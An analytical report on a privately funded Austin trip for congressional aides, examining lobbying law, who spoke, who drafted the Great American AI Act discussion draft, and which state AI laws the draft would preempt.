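Donor disclosure is the reform that would most reduce the uncertainty about who paid for the Austin trip. The House could require a sponsor to list on its form everyone who gave it more than, say, $5,000 in the past year. Readers would then know whether Google or Samsung had helped pay for a trip that included a visit to the company.

The usual objection to donor disclosure is privacy, since donors to unpopular causes may face harassment. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state. A House rule would be easier to defend, because nobody has to sponsor congressional travel and the House can decide which gifts its own employees may take. A practical objection is that companies could give through an intermediary, such as a trade association, and the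 form would then show only the association's name, though even that would be informative for the ITI Institute.

Disclosure alone would not shorten the trips. The House could do that by requiring sponsors to count an affiliated organisation's lobbyists as their own when they answer question 8. Under that rule, the institute would have been limited to a one-day event because of ITI's lobbyists. But affiliation would be hard to define. Organisations could easily avoid a test based on a shared address by moving. A test based on shared directors or funding would also cover environmental, religious and human rights charities that have a lobbying arm, and some of them would object as strongly as the technology industry.

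A third option is for Congress to pay for its own aides' travel. If all 17,000 trips since 2012 had cost what the institute spent on a typical aide in Austin, the total would be about $30 million, or around $2.5 million a year. The true figure would be much higher because many of the trips were overseas, but it would still be small for an institution of that size. Voters may not like paying for aides to visit a baseball park, even if the visit is educational. Offices might also send fewer people, so aides who write technology law would see less of the technology.

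Defenders of the present system think contact between aides and lobbyists is valuable. Kelle Strickland, who runs the Congressional Institute and used to be counsel to the chair of the House Ethics Committee, told Przybyla that many Washington professionals are former congressional staff with "incredible insight" into what Congress needs. That is a reasonable argument for letting aides meet lobbyists, but a weaker one for letting the lobbyists' clients pay for the hotel, since the two groups could meet in Washington at little cost.

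None of these changes looks likely soon. The members who would have to vote for them also take privately paid trips, or employ people who do. Holman thinks Congress tightens its own rules only when the public demands it, and that the public pays attention only after a scandal. The Austin trip is unlikely to become that scandal because, as far as the filings show, it complied with the rules, whereas Abramoff had broken the law.

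## Whether the visit was education or lobbying

The ITI Institute called the Austin visit educational, while Sludge wrote in its summary that the aides met lobbyists. Both descriptions could be accurate, since an engineer can teach an aide a lot about making chips with a government affairs colleague present. Whether the visit legally counts as lobbying depends on what a company's representative said and on whose behalf, regardless of whether the aides learned anything.

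### What counts as lobbying

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires people who regularly lobby the federal government to register and report it. Its basic unit is the "lobbying contact." Under the wording in the U.S. Senate's *Definitions*, an oral or written communication is a lobbying contact if it meets three conditions:

1. It goes to a covered official. Anyone who works for a member of Congress, a committee or a party leader's office is one, so all ten Austin travellers were.
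2. Someone makes it on behalf of a client, which can be the speaker's own employer.
3. It concerns federal legislation (including mere proposals), a federal rule or policy, the running of a federal programme, or a nomination that needs Senate confirmation.

The Act has nineteen exceptions, including testimony to a committee, speeches available to the public, and requests for a meeting that don't try to influence anyone. None is for education or tours. One covers answers to an official's request for specific information, but only if the answer is in writing. So if an aide asked at dinner what a company thought of a federal bill, a spoken answer would probably be a lobbying contact, while the same answer sent by email might not be. The exception for public officials doesn't cover the University of Texas staff, because the Act doesn't count college and university employees as public officials.

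A briefing or site tour involves no lobbying contact as long as the hosts only explain how things work. For example, a manager who shows aides around a chip factory and explains why the machines cost so much is giving a briefing. If the manager adds that Congress should extend the tax credit for chip factories, that remark is a lobbying contact, however brief it is.

Relationship-building is harder to classify. Getting to know an aide is not a lobbying contact, but the Act's broader term, "lobbying activities," also covers work that supports such contacts. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), which lacks the force of law, explains that an exempt conversation still counts as lobbying activity if it supports a later contact. In one of its examples, a lobbyist who was once a member's chief of staff calls that member and asks only about the status of a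 bill. Her client presumably expects the call to be part of an effort to influence the member. In another example, recent graduates read survey questions to aides and write down the answers, which is not lobbying.

On that reasoning, a company that used the Austin trip to get to know committee counsels, and was already planning to ask them for something in July, was probably engaged in lobbying activity, while a company that only wanted to show the aides its factory was not. The aides could have seen no difference between the two visits.

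A person counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact for a client and spend at least 20% of their working time for that client on lobbying activities over three months. A company with its own lobbyists must register only if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. In an example from the U.S. House of Representatives guidance, two lawyers work for the same client. One spends 15% of her time on lobbying and makes some contacts, the other spends 25% but makes none, and neither is a lobbyist. A chief technology officer who pressed aides on export controls twice a year would be lobbying both times but would never appear in the register.

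### Who spoke in Austin

The final agenda that the ITI Institute filed lists 34 speakers, including the institute's own executive director, who spoke on the bus from the airport. By job title, they divide as follows:

| Job | Speakers |
|---|---|
| Policy, government affairs or public affairs | 11 |
| Engineering, operations and other business roles | 16 |
| University staff | 4 |
| Baseball club staff | 2 |
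| ITI Institute | 1 |
| Total | 34 |

About a third of the speakers therefore had jobs that involve dealing with governments or the public on policy. In the version from before the trip, 8 of 29 did. The increase came from Google, which replaced a YouTube manager with another policy specialist, and from Applied Materials and Samsung, which each added someone from government affairs. A couple of titles are borderline. For example, Dell's "consultant, public affairs" might work mainly with the press, which would make the count ten.

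The policy staff appeared in six of the twelve sessions, which together lasted nine and a quarter hours. They were concentrated on the first evening, when all four of Google's speakers and two of the three speakers at the dinner afterwards worked on policy. At Dell and Samsung, technical and business staff outnumbered them. AMD, Amazon and Cisco listed no policy speakers. Most of what the aides heard on Wednesday and Thursday therefore came from people who build or run things, which supports the institute's description of the trip.

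Sludge's word "lobbyists" is fair in the everyday sense, since a vice president for government affairs is paid to influence governments. But a search did not confirm that any of the eleven was legally registered as a lobbyist, and the evidence suggests that three were not. A *Lobbying Report* (2026) signed in July came from the office suite that ITI shares with the institute and is almost certainly ITI's. It lists nine lobbyists, but not ITI's general counsel, who spoke at the first dinner. Another *Lobbying Report* (2026), which appears to be Dell's, lists neither of that company's two policy speakers.

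The status of the other eight is unclear. Google's staff would be especially hard to check because the company files its lobbying reports through a subsidiary, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*. Google called the arrangement "a technical change" that complies with the law, while William Luneburg, a law professor who co-edited a manual on lobbying, called it a "shell game." If Luneburg is right that the reports should cover both Google and the subsidiary, a Google employee could be lobbying without appearing in them.

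Four of the eleven also had regional or state jobs: Google's head of public policy for the South, Waymo's policy manager for the Southwest, Schneider Electric's government relations manager for Texas and Tennessee, and Samsung's director of state and local affairs. The Act doesn't count lobbying of state governments, so someone could lobby the Texas legislature full-time without having to register in Washington. These four were probably also the speakers who knew most about state technology laws, which is relevant given what the draft proposed a week later.

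Nvidia's speaker had a different advantage because he used to work on energy, science and AI policy for the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, according to USEA's *Levi Patterson*. A former aide knows what aides need and how they like to hear it, which makes his briefing better and also makes it easier for him to call them later.

### Missing speakers and private conversations

No item on the agenda mentions a pending bill or a state AI law, and the list of speakers includes no one from a consumer group, a labour union or a state agency. The ITI Institute had told the Ethics Committee that the trip would bring together experts from technology companies and "the public sector," but the only public employees who spoke were the four from the university. A state official would have been easy to find, since Austin is the capital of Texas and the aides' hotel was a few blocks from the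 Capitol.

The gap is clearest at the Amazon warehouse. The agenda promised to cover worker safety and the effects of automation on jobs, but the only listed speaker was the site's senior operations manager. The manager may have been frank, but a warehouse worker might have described the robots differently, and the aides had no scheduled chance to hear from one.

The agenda also stated the conclusions of some sessions in advance. Google's would highlight how the company's innovations "drive U.S. economic leadership," and Cisco's would explain why securing the infrastructure beneath AI "is a national imperative." Neither statement includes a request to Congress, so neither would be a lobbying contact as written, though both could easily lead into a request.

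In the July *Lobbying Report*, ITI disclosed lobbying the House on most of the subjects the institute had used to choose its invitees, including AI, export controls and permitting reform. Some overlap is natural when a trade association and its affiliated charity cover the same industry. Still, it means that ITI wanted to persuade most of the people the institute wanted to educate.

The agenda doesn't record what people said outside the presentations. The two evening programmes lasted almost four hours, and hosts also spoke at both lunches. The agenda names only "featured" speakers, so companies may have sent people whom the institute didn't list. Congress was already debating preemption, so an aide could easily have asked about it.

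Lobbying reports don't fill this gap. They list the subjects, the chamber or agency, and the lobbyists' names, but not individual conversations or the officials contacted. ITI's entry on AI policy includes the phrase "Issues related to artificial intelligence" but doesn't mention the draft or preemption. The report would look the same whether ITI's general counsel spent the whole first dinner arguing against state laws or never brought them up.

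Someone in Austin probably made a lobbying contact, given that eleven policy specialists spent so much time at the table with ten aides chosen for their policy work. Such contacts probably did not take up much of the three days. Most of the schedule was briefings and tours, led by people who knew their subject and had an interest in how the aides saw it.

### Other trips for congressional aides

Trips to learn about AI were rare until a few years ago. LegiStorm (2024), a company that collects data on Congress, counted 24 privately funded trips in 2022 whose paperwork listed AI as a purpose. The number rose to about 80 in 2023 and had reached 89 by around mid-2024. By then, sponsors had spent nearly $500,000 that year, over $350,000 more than in 2023. LegiStorm seems to count each traveller as a separate trip, because all 24 trips in 2022 were to a single event at Stanford University. On that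 basis, the Austin visit would count as ten trips. A search found no comparable figures for 2025 or 2026.

Stanford still runs its boot camp, a three-day AI course for congressional aides. It is the best available example of a mostly educational trip. The university was the sole sponsor in August 2025, according to a filing published by the Clerk of the House, and expected to spend about $2,100 on each aide. It presented the course as a way to help aides "think critically about regulating and governing" AI.

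Stanford's syllabus lists 45 speakers, not counting moderators. Five came from companies, including Google, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and nearly all the others worked at the university or a national laboratory. The sessions covered privacy, bias in data, job losses and ways of governing AI, and they dealt with regulation more openly than the Austin hosts planned to. But a law professor giving a personal opinion about a bill usually isn't making a lobbying contact, because that requires a client.

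Stanford isn't a perfect model, however. It promised "pioneers from civil society organizations" in the course description, but the syllabus lists no speaker from a consumer or advocacy group. The university also has ties to industry. OpenAI's chief financial officer, who spoke at one of the dinners, co-chairs an advisory group for a Stanford research lab. And a classroom lecture can't show aides the inside of a chip factory.

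The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group whose members include Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, paid for aides to attend CES, its Las Vegas electronics show, about 400 times between 2012 and 2023, according to the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism. It also paid for around 34 trips by House members. One of those members, Obernolte, went in 2022 with his son and gave opening remarks on a cybersecurity panel. In 2024, the association brought at least 42 House aides, half of whom worked for the Energy and Commerce Committee or one of its members.

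At the 2024 show, Microsoft's senior director for US AI policy, a registered lobbyist, told an audience that included congressional aides that the country "could really use a federal privacy law." That comes very close to a lobbying contact, unless the exception for public speeches applies. A former Republican committee aide who had attended several times told the Howard Center that the association doesn't aim for balanced panels and is "presenting a viewpoint." The association's chief executive, Gary Shapiro, defended the visits by calling the travel law "extremely restrictive" and arguing that it limits what lawmakers can learn about new technology.

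Two Democratic fundraising consultants founded the Innovative Future Collective, a nonprofit partly funded by Google and Amazon. Its trips include briefings by companies' policy executives for committee counsels and chiefs of staff. Shaw described this format, which closely resembles Google's session in Austin. Moore reported that the aides had toured Meta, Amazon and two defence contractors, Palantir and Anduril, and had stayed in a five-star hotel in London.

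The collective says that its programme lets lawmakers "directly witness AI's capabilities" and that it does no advocacy itself. That may be true, but a sponsor can avoid lobbying while its guests listen to a company's policy team for an hour. This also applies to the ITI Institute.

Two months after the Austin trip, the centrist group Center Forward flew House aides to Seattle, San Francisco and Vancouver. The group is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can lobby freely, and it does not disclose its donors. But Amazon and Salesforce, both of which the aides visited, have disclosed funding it, and Salesforce has reported giving $125,000 since the start of 2025, according to *Dark Money Group Sends Staffers to Tech and Pharma HQs* (Shaw, 2026).

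Salesforce executives briefed the aides on how Congress should set "AI guardrails". If that description is accurate, the briefing meets all three conditions for a lobbying contact, and nothing on the Austin agenda comes as close to meeting them. Center Forward had also invited a policy adviser to Trahan, the draft's co-author, for "insights on negotiations" over a federal framework for advanced AI. Center Forward described the Seattle trip more broadly to the Ethics Committee, saying the programme would cover how companies develop and use AI, and consumer protection.

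The Austin trip was less openly about policy than Center Forward's and much less varied than Stanford's. Unlike Stanford's, it included several hours inside places that make chips and chipmaking equipment.

### Who else could teach Congress

The best argument for trips like the one to Austin is that Congress has to regulate industries it doesn't understand very well, and companies have much of the knowledge it needs. An aide who has seen a clean room will probably ask better questions about export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Howard Center for Investigative Journalism reported that an aide to the Senate Finance Committee, speaking on a CES panel in 2024, praised the association's staff and members for bringing "such valuable information to us for policymaking." Some former aides asked why talking to lobbyists in Las Vegas should be more suspicious than talking to them in Washington.

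This argument is stronger for some subjects than others. Seeing a factory or a power system teaches aides something about semiconductors, energy and permitting, which were on the institute's list of topics. It doesn't help them much in deciding whether states should regulate AI models. For that, they need to know what the state laws require, what they cost developers and whom they protect. The companies know a lot about the costs but have less reason to discuss the benefits.

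Critics object that only well-funded interests can offer such visits. Spending is certainly one-sided. Eleven large technology companies and their leading trade associations spent $41.8 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, or about the cost of the Austin trip every two hours, according to Issue One (2026), which campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI at least once in 2025, though they also worked for hospitals, media companies and other businesses whose interests may differ from the technology industry's.

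The trip itself cost only about $17,000, which a national consumer group could probably raise. Such a group could take aides to meet people whom a hiring algorithm had rejected, or families living next to a data centre. But it would struggle to match an industry trip that offers staff who arrange such visits for a living, two hours with a chief technology officer, and a supercomputer to look at, so aides who have time for one trip a year will mostly choose the industry's.

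Congress used to have its own technical advisers. The Office of Technology Assessment, which began work in 1974, studied new technologies for lawmakers, on subjects from acid rain to polygraph accuracy. Congress closed it in 1995 under Speaker Newt Gingrich. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) argued for rebuilding it, pointing out that six of the largest technology companies together employ two lobbyists for every three members of Congress. Moran writes for the Revolving Door Project, which scrutinises corporate influence on government, and blames the closure on conservative hostility to independent expertise. Republicans at the time argued that the office was slow and duplicated the work of other agencies.

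Their concern about speed was reasonable. The office's larger studies often took more than a year, and a report on AI models that took that long would be out of date by the time it was published. A new office would have to publish short analyses quickly and update them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has had a technology assessment team since 2019, so Congress could expand that team instead of creating a new agency. Either way, in-house experts could work out how much state AI laws cost developers and what people would lose without those laws, questions on which no Austin host was neutral.

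Reports can't replace visits, but in-house experts could organise the visits too. They could pick the hosts, add a union representative at the warehouse and a state official at dinner, and charge the travel to Congress. Most companies would probably still agree to host, since few would turn away the committee that writes their rules. The aides would still see the clean room, but the industry would no longer control the guest list or choose the speakers.

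## Who was drafting the bill

Sludge's headline describes the Austin travellers as aides "drafting" a federal AI bill. No public evidence shows that any of the ten wrote part of the draft, and no aide to the six members who released it went on the trip. Some of the travellers have jobs that could let them change the bill later, so the headline's accuracy depends on whether "drafting" includes later changes.

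### How the House writes a bill

A House bill usually starts with an aide to the member who will sponsor it. The aide writes an outline, often borrowing from older bills, state laws or text that a trade association or advocacy group has sent in. The aide then takes it to the Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers turn members' policies into statutory language. The lawyers send back a draft with questions, and the draft may go through many versions.

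Meanwhile, the aide shows the text to other offices whose support the member wants, and often to the counsels of the committee that will probably receive the bill. Outside groups can also comment at this stage if the aide shows them the text. Once a member introduces the bill, the Speaker refers it to one or more committees on the advice of the House Parliamentarian. If a committee takes up the bill, its chair's counsels often write a replacement for the whole text before the markup, a meeting where committee members amend the bill and vote on it. Party leaders then decide whether the full House will vote, and can demand more changes first.

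Aides can therefore work on a bill in four quite different ways:

- **Writing the text.** This is mostly the job of the sponsors' aides and the Legislative Counsel's lawyers.
- **Negotiating it.** Aides and members settle what the text has to achieve, such as how many years an override of state law should last.
- **Handling it in committee.** Counsels prepare hearings, explain the bill to committee members and draft amendments.
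- **Advising a member who will vote on it.** Nearly every House office does this for nearly every major bill.

One person can do several of these jobs. When a committee chair sponsors a bill, the committee's counsels may write it, negotiate it and see it through the markup. But "drafting" normally means writing the bill or, more loosely, negotiating it.

### The members behind the draft

*Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, calls the draft the result of "bipartisan collaboration between the two members." Four colleagues "joined in releasing" it: Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, and Democrats Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia and Scott Peters of California. That wording suggests that Obernolte's and Trahan's offices did most of the drafting. Peters also sounds more like a supporter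 than an author in his statement, in which he thanked the two for their leadership and wanted to hear how the people affected felt about the draft.

*Congress set to unveil AI draft that would preempt state laws* (Wendler, Bordelon and colleagues, 2026), a Politico article from the morning of the draft's release, described "delicate talks between the two lawmakers." Obernolte and Trahan had to agree on whether to override state AI safety laws, whether to require federal vetting of AI models, and when states could start regulating AI development again.

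The ITI Institute invited two aides to Obernolte, two to Houchin and one to Peters, but none of the five went to Austin. It listed nobody from the offices of Trahan, Franklin or Subramanyam.

Trahan's absence from the list is some evidence that the institute did not plan the trip around this draft. A sponsor that wanted to reach the bill's drafters and knew she was one of them would have invited her aides, but the institute may not have known. Zweifel-Keegan wrote around the time of the release in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that her role in the negotiations had become clear only "recently."

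The White House may also have influenced the draft. Zweifel-Keegan mentioned a rumour that it had worked with Obernolte on the bill's priorities, though it was unclear how closely. If anyone outside the six members' offices shaped the text, White House officials are more likely to have done so than most of the Austin travellers.

### Which committee would handle it

A discussion draft is not assigned to a committee, because the Speaker refers a bill only after a member introduces it. Energy and Commerce is the most likely main committee for this draft. DLA Piper's *US Federal*, a law firm's briefing on the draft, calls Energy and Commerce the committee of jurisdiction for various AI and technology matters. Obernolte, Trahan, Houchin and Peters all sit on the committee.

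Parts of the bill would probably go to other committees too. The draft would raise fines for fraud committed with the help of AI, which the Judiciary Committee normally handles. It would also give legal standing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests AI models. The Science Committee usually handles bills about the office's parent agency. The institute invited two Science Committee aides, but neither went on the trip.

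Two Energy and Commerce subcommittees can claim jurisdiction over AI, so Shaw wasn't quite right to write that the trip included senior counsels on the subcommittee "that oversees AI." The two travellers whom the institute listed under a subcommittee both worked for Communications and Technology. Obernolte and Trahan sit on Commerce, Manufacturing and Trade, which deals with consumer protection and probably has the stronger claim to a bill regulating AI developers. The institute invited three counsels from that subcommittee, but none of them went.

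Shaw's description has some support, though. The senior counsel from Communications and Technology referred to "issues in our jurisdiction, specifically the uses of AI" on the form requesting approval for the trip, which the Clerk of the House published. "Our" could mean the whole committee's or the subcommittee's, but either way, someone who handles AI for Energy and Commerce would be an obvious person to consult about the draft.

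### Whether the committee's counsels helped

The committee's counsels have probably written this kind of provision before. Zweifel-Keegan's *Policy analysis* reported that in May 2025, Energy and Commerce published text for a budget bill that would have temporarily stopped states from enforcing their AI laws. Because that text came from the committee, its counsels presumably wrote it or worked closely with those who did.

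Obernolte and Trahan, by contrast, released the 2026 draft under their own names, and neither has a leadership role on the committee. Brett Guthrie, the committee's chair, was not among the six. If his counsels had written the draft, he would probably have released it himself or at least joined them.

The three Energy and Commerce lawyers on the trip could still have made a smaller contribution. Wendler and colleagues spoke to more than a dozen people who knew about the draft before it came out, so its terms were evidently known outside the offices that wrote it. Two members of the committee preparing a long bill on a subject within its jurisdiction would normally ask its counsels for comments. It is more likely than not that at least one of the three lawyers had seen or discussed some of the text before 4 June. It is much less likely that any of them wrote a substantial part of it, and a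 search found no direct evidence of either.

### When the terms were settled

Parts of the draft are much older than the Austin trip. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the draft incorporates provisions from several bipartisan bills, on subjects including cybersecurity, AI education, fraud and whistleblower protection. One of these is the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, a "longstanding" measure to give the AI standards centre a statutory basis. Another section would renew a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats. Politico called the bill to renew that law "long-stalled."

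The override of state laws is harder to date. The White House published its own framework for federal AI legislation around 20 March. A week later, Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) reported renewed momentum in Washington but "no roadmap" for passing a law. By early June, AI policy specialists had been expecting Obernolte's bill for "many weeks," according to Zweifel-Keegan, and were already lobbying over it.

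Trahan's critics knew about the override before they saw the published text. State lawmakers in Massachusetts and New York had warned her against it, and Roll Call reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation began running ads in Massachusetts the week of the release, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI legislation. The idea of overriding some state laws was therefore almost certainly under discussion before the aides flew to Austin.

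The details may have come later. Politico called the length of the override "a major sticking point" but did not report when Obernolte and Trahan agreed on three years. They may also have taken the requirement for outside audits from Illinois, whose legislature passed an AI safety bill with a similar one shortly before the draft's release. Zweifel-Keegan thought the timing was probably no coincidence. But state bills are public while legislators debate them, so Obernolte and Trahan could have borrowed the idea weeks earlier.

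Some important terms may therefore still have been open from 26 to 28 May. If so, companies would have had good reason to lobby the two negotiators then, but the Austin trip would have been a poor way to do it because neither negotiator had an aide there. A counsel could have passed on something heard over dinner, but a company that wanted to change the draft could have called Obernolte's office.

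A limited search found no earlier version of the text. Without one, nobody outside the negotiations can tell which terms changed in the last week.

### What the ten travellers could do with the bill

Based on their jobs, the ten fit into the four roles roughly as follows:

| Where the traveller worked | Most likely role | Connection with the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and Commerce (three lawyers) | Handling it in committee | Probably the main committee for the bill |
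| Homeland Security | Handling part of it in committee | Renewal of the 2015 cyber law |
| Emmer's office | Advising party leaders | Counting votes if the bill reaches the full House |
| Lieu's office | Advising a member | Lieu opposed the draft |
| Langworthy's office | Advising a member | A vote in Energy and Commerce and another in the full House |
| Buchanan's office | Advising a member | A vote in the full House |
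| Foreign Affairs | Little or none | A possible interest in the passages on international standards |
| China select committee | Little or none | The committee can investigate but cannot take up bills |

Nobody in the table is known to have helped write or negotiate the draft. The three Energy and Commerce lawyers come closest, but they probably didn't all work for the same party. The institute's invitation list includes two chief counsels for Communications and Technology, presumably one for each party. Only one of them travelled, and the Ethics Committee wrote to that counsel at a different office from the senior counsel, who worked for the Republican chair. So the chief counsel who travelled probably worked for the committee's Democrats, led by Frank Pallone of New Jersey. In the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI*, Pallone argued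 for learning from the work of state and local governments "rather than blanket moratoriums." A counsel who worked for him might well have wanted to narrow or remove the override.

The Homeland Security aide worked for the cybersecurity subcommittee and so was plausibly interested in the renewal of the cyber law. But that provision has little to do with state AI rules.

Lieu's legislative director is the most interesting case because Lieu had sponsored a different federal AI bill. MLex's *US Reps. Lieu, Obernolte introduce American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) dates that bill to 27 April, a month before the trip. Lieu and Obernolte wrote it to carry out the recommendations of a bipartisan AI task force they had led in the previous Congress. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill* mentions AI standards, research, government use of AI, education, support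 for workers and crimes committed with AI.

Several of those subjects also appear in the June draft, so Lieu's office may have helped write passages that ended up in it, or similar ones. This is the best argument for calling any of the travellers a drafter, but it is weak. Politico reported that Lieu had balked at the override of state laws, and Sludge's headline is about that override.

The separate Democratic task force that Lieu helps lead is formally called the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy. By 5 March the commission was developing its own policy framework, according to a letter from the Congressional Labor Caucus (2026). In the request that the Clerk of the House published, Lieu's legislative director cited the commission and Lieu's seat on the Judiciary Committee as reasons for going to Austin, and did not mention Obernolte and Trahan's draft.

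On the day the draft came out, Lieu and his two fellow co-chairs wrote in the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and that they did not support it "as it currently stands." An aide to Lieu might have been working on a rival federal AI bill in June, but is very unlikely to have been drafting this one.

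### How far the headline holds

The phrase "staffers drafting federal AI bill" is unsupported as a description of who wrote the June draft. Shaw's open paragraphs give no evidence for it, and what is known about the negotiations suggests that other people wrote the draft. His weaker wording in the body, about offices that will decide the fate of AI legislation, is much better. It fits the Energy and Commerce lawyers and Emmer's adviser well, although it somewhat overstates the China select committee's role.

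One could defend the headline by reading "drafting" more loosely, since the text was still changing when Sludge published the article. On 9 June, the day before, Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026) reported that Trahan hoped for action that year. If Energy and Commerce took up the bill, the committee's counsels would probably rewrite parts of it, and some of the people who went to Austin would then be drafting it in the ordinary sense, but in June this was still a prediction.

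Obernolte and Trahan could settle the question most simply by naming the aides who worked on the text and saying whether any committee counsel contributed. Emails between their offices and the committee would be stronger evidence, as would the Legislative Counsel's file of successive drafts. But the Legislative Counsel keeps its work for members confidential, and the Freedom of Information Act does not apply to Congress, so a leak is the most likely source. A draft from before 26 May would show which terms Obernolte and Trahan had settled before the aides left for Austin, and a covering email might show who had been asked to comment.

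## What "blocking state AI rules" means in the draft

The draft would block far fewer state laws than Shaw's article implies. He wrote that it would bar states from enacting new AI regulations for three years, but it covers only state laws on the development of AI models and would not affect most laws on how people and companies use AI. On model development, it goes further than he described, because it would override existing state laws as well as new ones.

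### How federal law overrides state law

Preemption is express when the text of a federal statute specifies which state laws it overrides. The Federal Meat Inspection Act, for example, bars states from adding their own requirements for how slaughterhouses operate. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court ruled that the act overrode California's rules on how slaughterhouses handle pigs that can't walk.

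Even if a statute has no such clause, courts can also find that Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left states no room, which is called field preemption. For instance, the Supreme Court held that Arizona could not make it a state crime for immigrants to go without their federal registration papers, because Congress had taken over the whole subject of registration.

Conflict preemption applies when nobody could obey both the federal and state laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. For example, federal law requires generic drug manufacturers to copy the brand-name label, so the Supreme Court held in 2011 that patients could not sue them under state law for failing to add a stronger warning.

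The draft relies on an express clause, so most of the argument about it is over how far the words reach.

Federal standards also differ in whether states can go beyond them. A floor sets a minimum, like the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, which many states exceed. A ceiling stops states from requiring more than the federal rule does, as the meat law does for slaughterhouses. Carson's complaint that the draft would create "a federal ceiling" is accurate for model development, where states could add nothing for three years, but not for state laws on the use of AI.

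A moratorium bars states from regulating without replacing their laws, while a replacement standard substitutes federal rules for state ones. The ten-year ban that the House passed in 2025 was a moratorium. The draft combines the two approaches. For the most powerful models, it would replace state safety laws with federal ones. But it would also override a California law that requires AI developers of every size to publish summaries of their training data, while exempting start-ups and open-source developers from any federal equivalent, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). For those developers, the effect would be a three-year moratorium.

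### What the draft would require of AI companies

Every page of the released text of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is time-stamped 9:26 a.m. on Tuesday 2 June. That left a weekend and two working days after the trip to change the text in response to anything an aide had heard in Austin.

Most of the safety rules apply to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. Only a few companies build them. The heaviest duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. These developers would have to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people,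 or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only harm that a model causes in one of a few ways, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would run the system. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, up from the $15 million it gets now, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Developers would have 15 days to tell CAISI about a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). They would have 24 hours if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Much of CAISI's other work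 would be writing voluntary guidelines.

The third-party audits would work as follows:

1. CAISI licenses private auditors, which the draft calls independent verification organisations, and can revoke their licences.
2. Each large developer hires a licensed auditor within a year of the law's enactment, and undergoes another audit every six months after that.
3. The auditor examines the company's unredacted records. It checks whether the company follows its own safety framework and whether the framework is good enough.
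4. The auditor reports to CAISI. Within 30 days of the audit, the company sends the office its own report on the main findings and what it will change, with the auditor's signed opinion on whether those changes are adequate.
5. The auditor can refer violations to the US attorney general and to any state attorney general who has opted in. If a violation poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must do so within seven days.

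Companies that broke the rules could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

This is stricter than any existing state law on AI models, but it has some weaknesses. The draft treats a company's safeguards as "acceptable" if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a developer that expects its model to cure diseases could justify a fairly large risk. The public also could not obtain the audit reports, because the draft exempts them from the Freedom of Information Act.

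Enforcement is another weak point. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but was unsure what would happen if an auditor found a company's safeguards inadequate. The government could penalise a company for failing to hire an auditor or withholding records, but it might not be able to make the company act on the auditor's advice. Bullock, who works at LawAI, reported that Trahan's office seemed willing to fix this.

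DLA Piper noted that the federal safety rules on transparency and audits would lapse after three years, the same term as the override of state laws. A company that put off its first audit until the deadline would go through only four or five before the requirement expired. The override appears to begin at enactment, so up to a year could pass with no federal audit while Illinois was unable to require one under its own law.

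### Which state laws it would override

Section 121 would override any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could not establish, keep in effect or enforce such a law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of the draft with state legislation. Development means what a developer does before releasing a model: setting training goals, training or fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy.

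The draft spares several kinds of state law:

- Laws of general applicability. Trahan's office gives civil rights, workplace protections, copyright, consumer privacy and child sexual abuse material as examples.
- Common-law remedies, such as suing a company over a defective product.
- Laws on what happens once a model has been deployed, including the sale and use of products that contain it.
- The powers that the draft itself gives to states, mainly the right of state attorneys general to see audit reports and sue developers.

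*House drops 300-page AI framework draft*, by Shapero and Nazzaro in The Hill's technology newsletter, says the draft would override state regulations targeting AI model development. It quotes Trahan's summary on the exceptions for general laws, common-law remedies and the use of AI. This description matches the draft's text, unlike Shaw's. Under the draft, a state could still pass a law next year on AI in hiring or on police use of facial recognition, but it could not require companies to test their models before release, the example Insurance Journal (2026) gave.

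Shaw's wording considerably exaggerates the effect. Most state laws on algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes, the two subjects he mentioned, regulate the use of AI, so they would probably survive. His headline, which refers only to blocking "state rules", is loose enough to be accurate.

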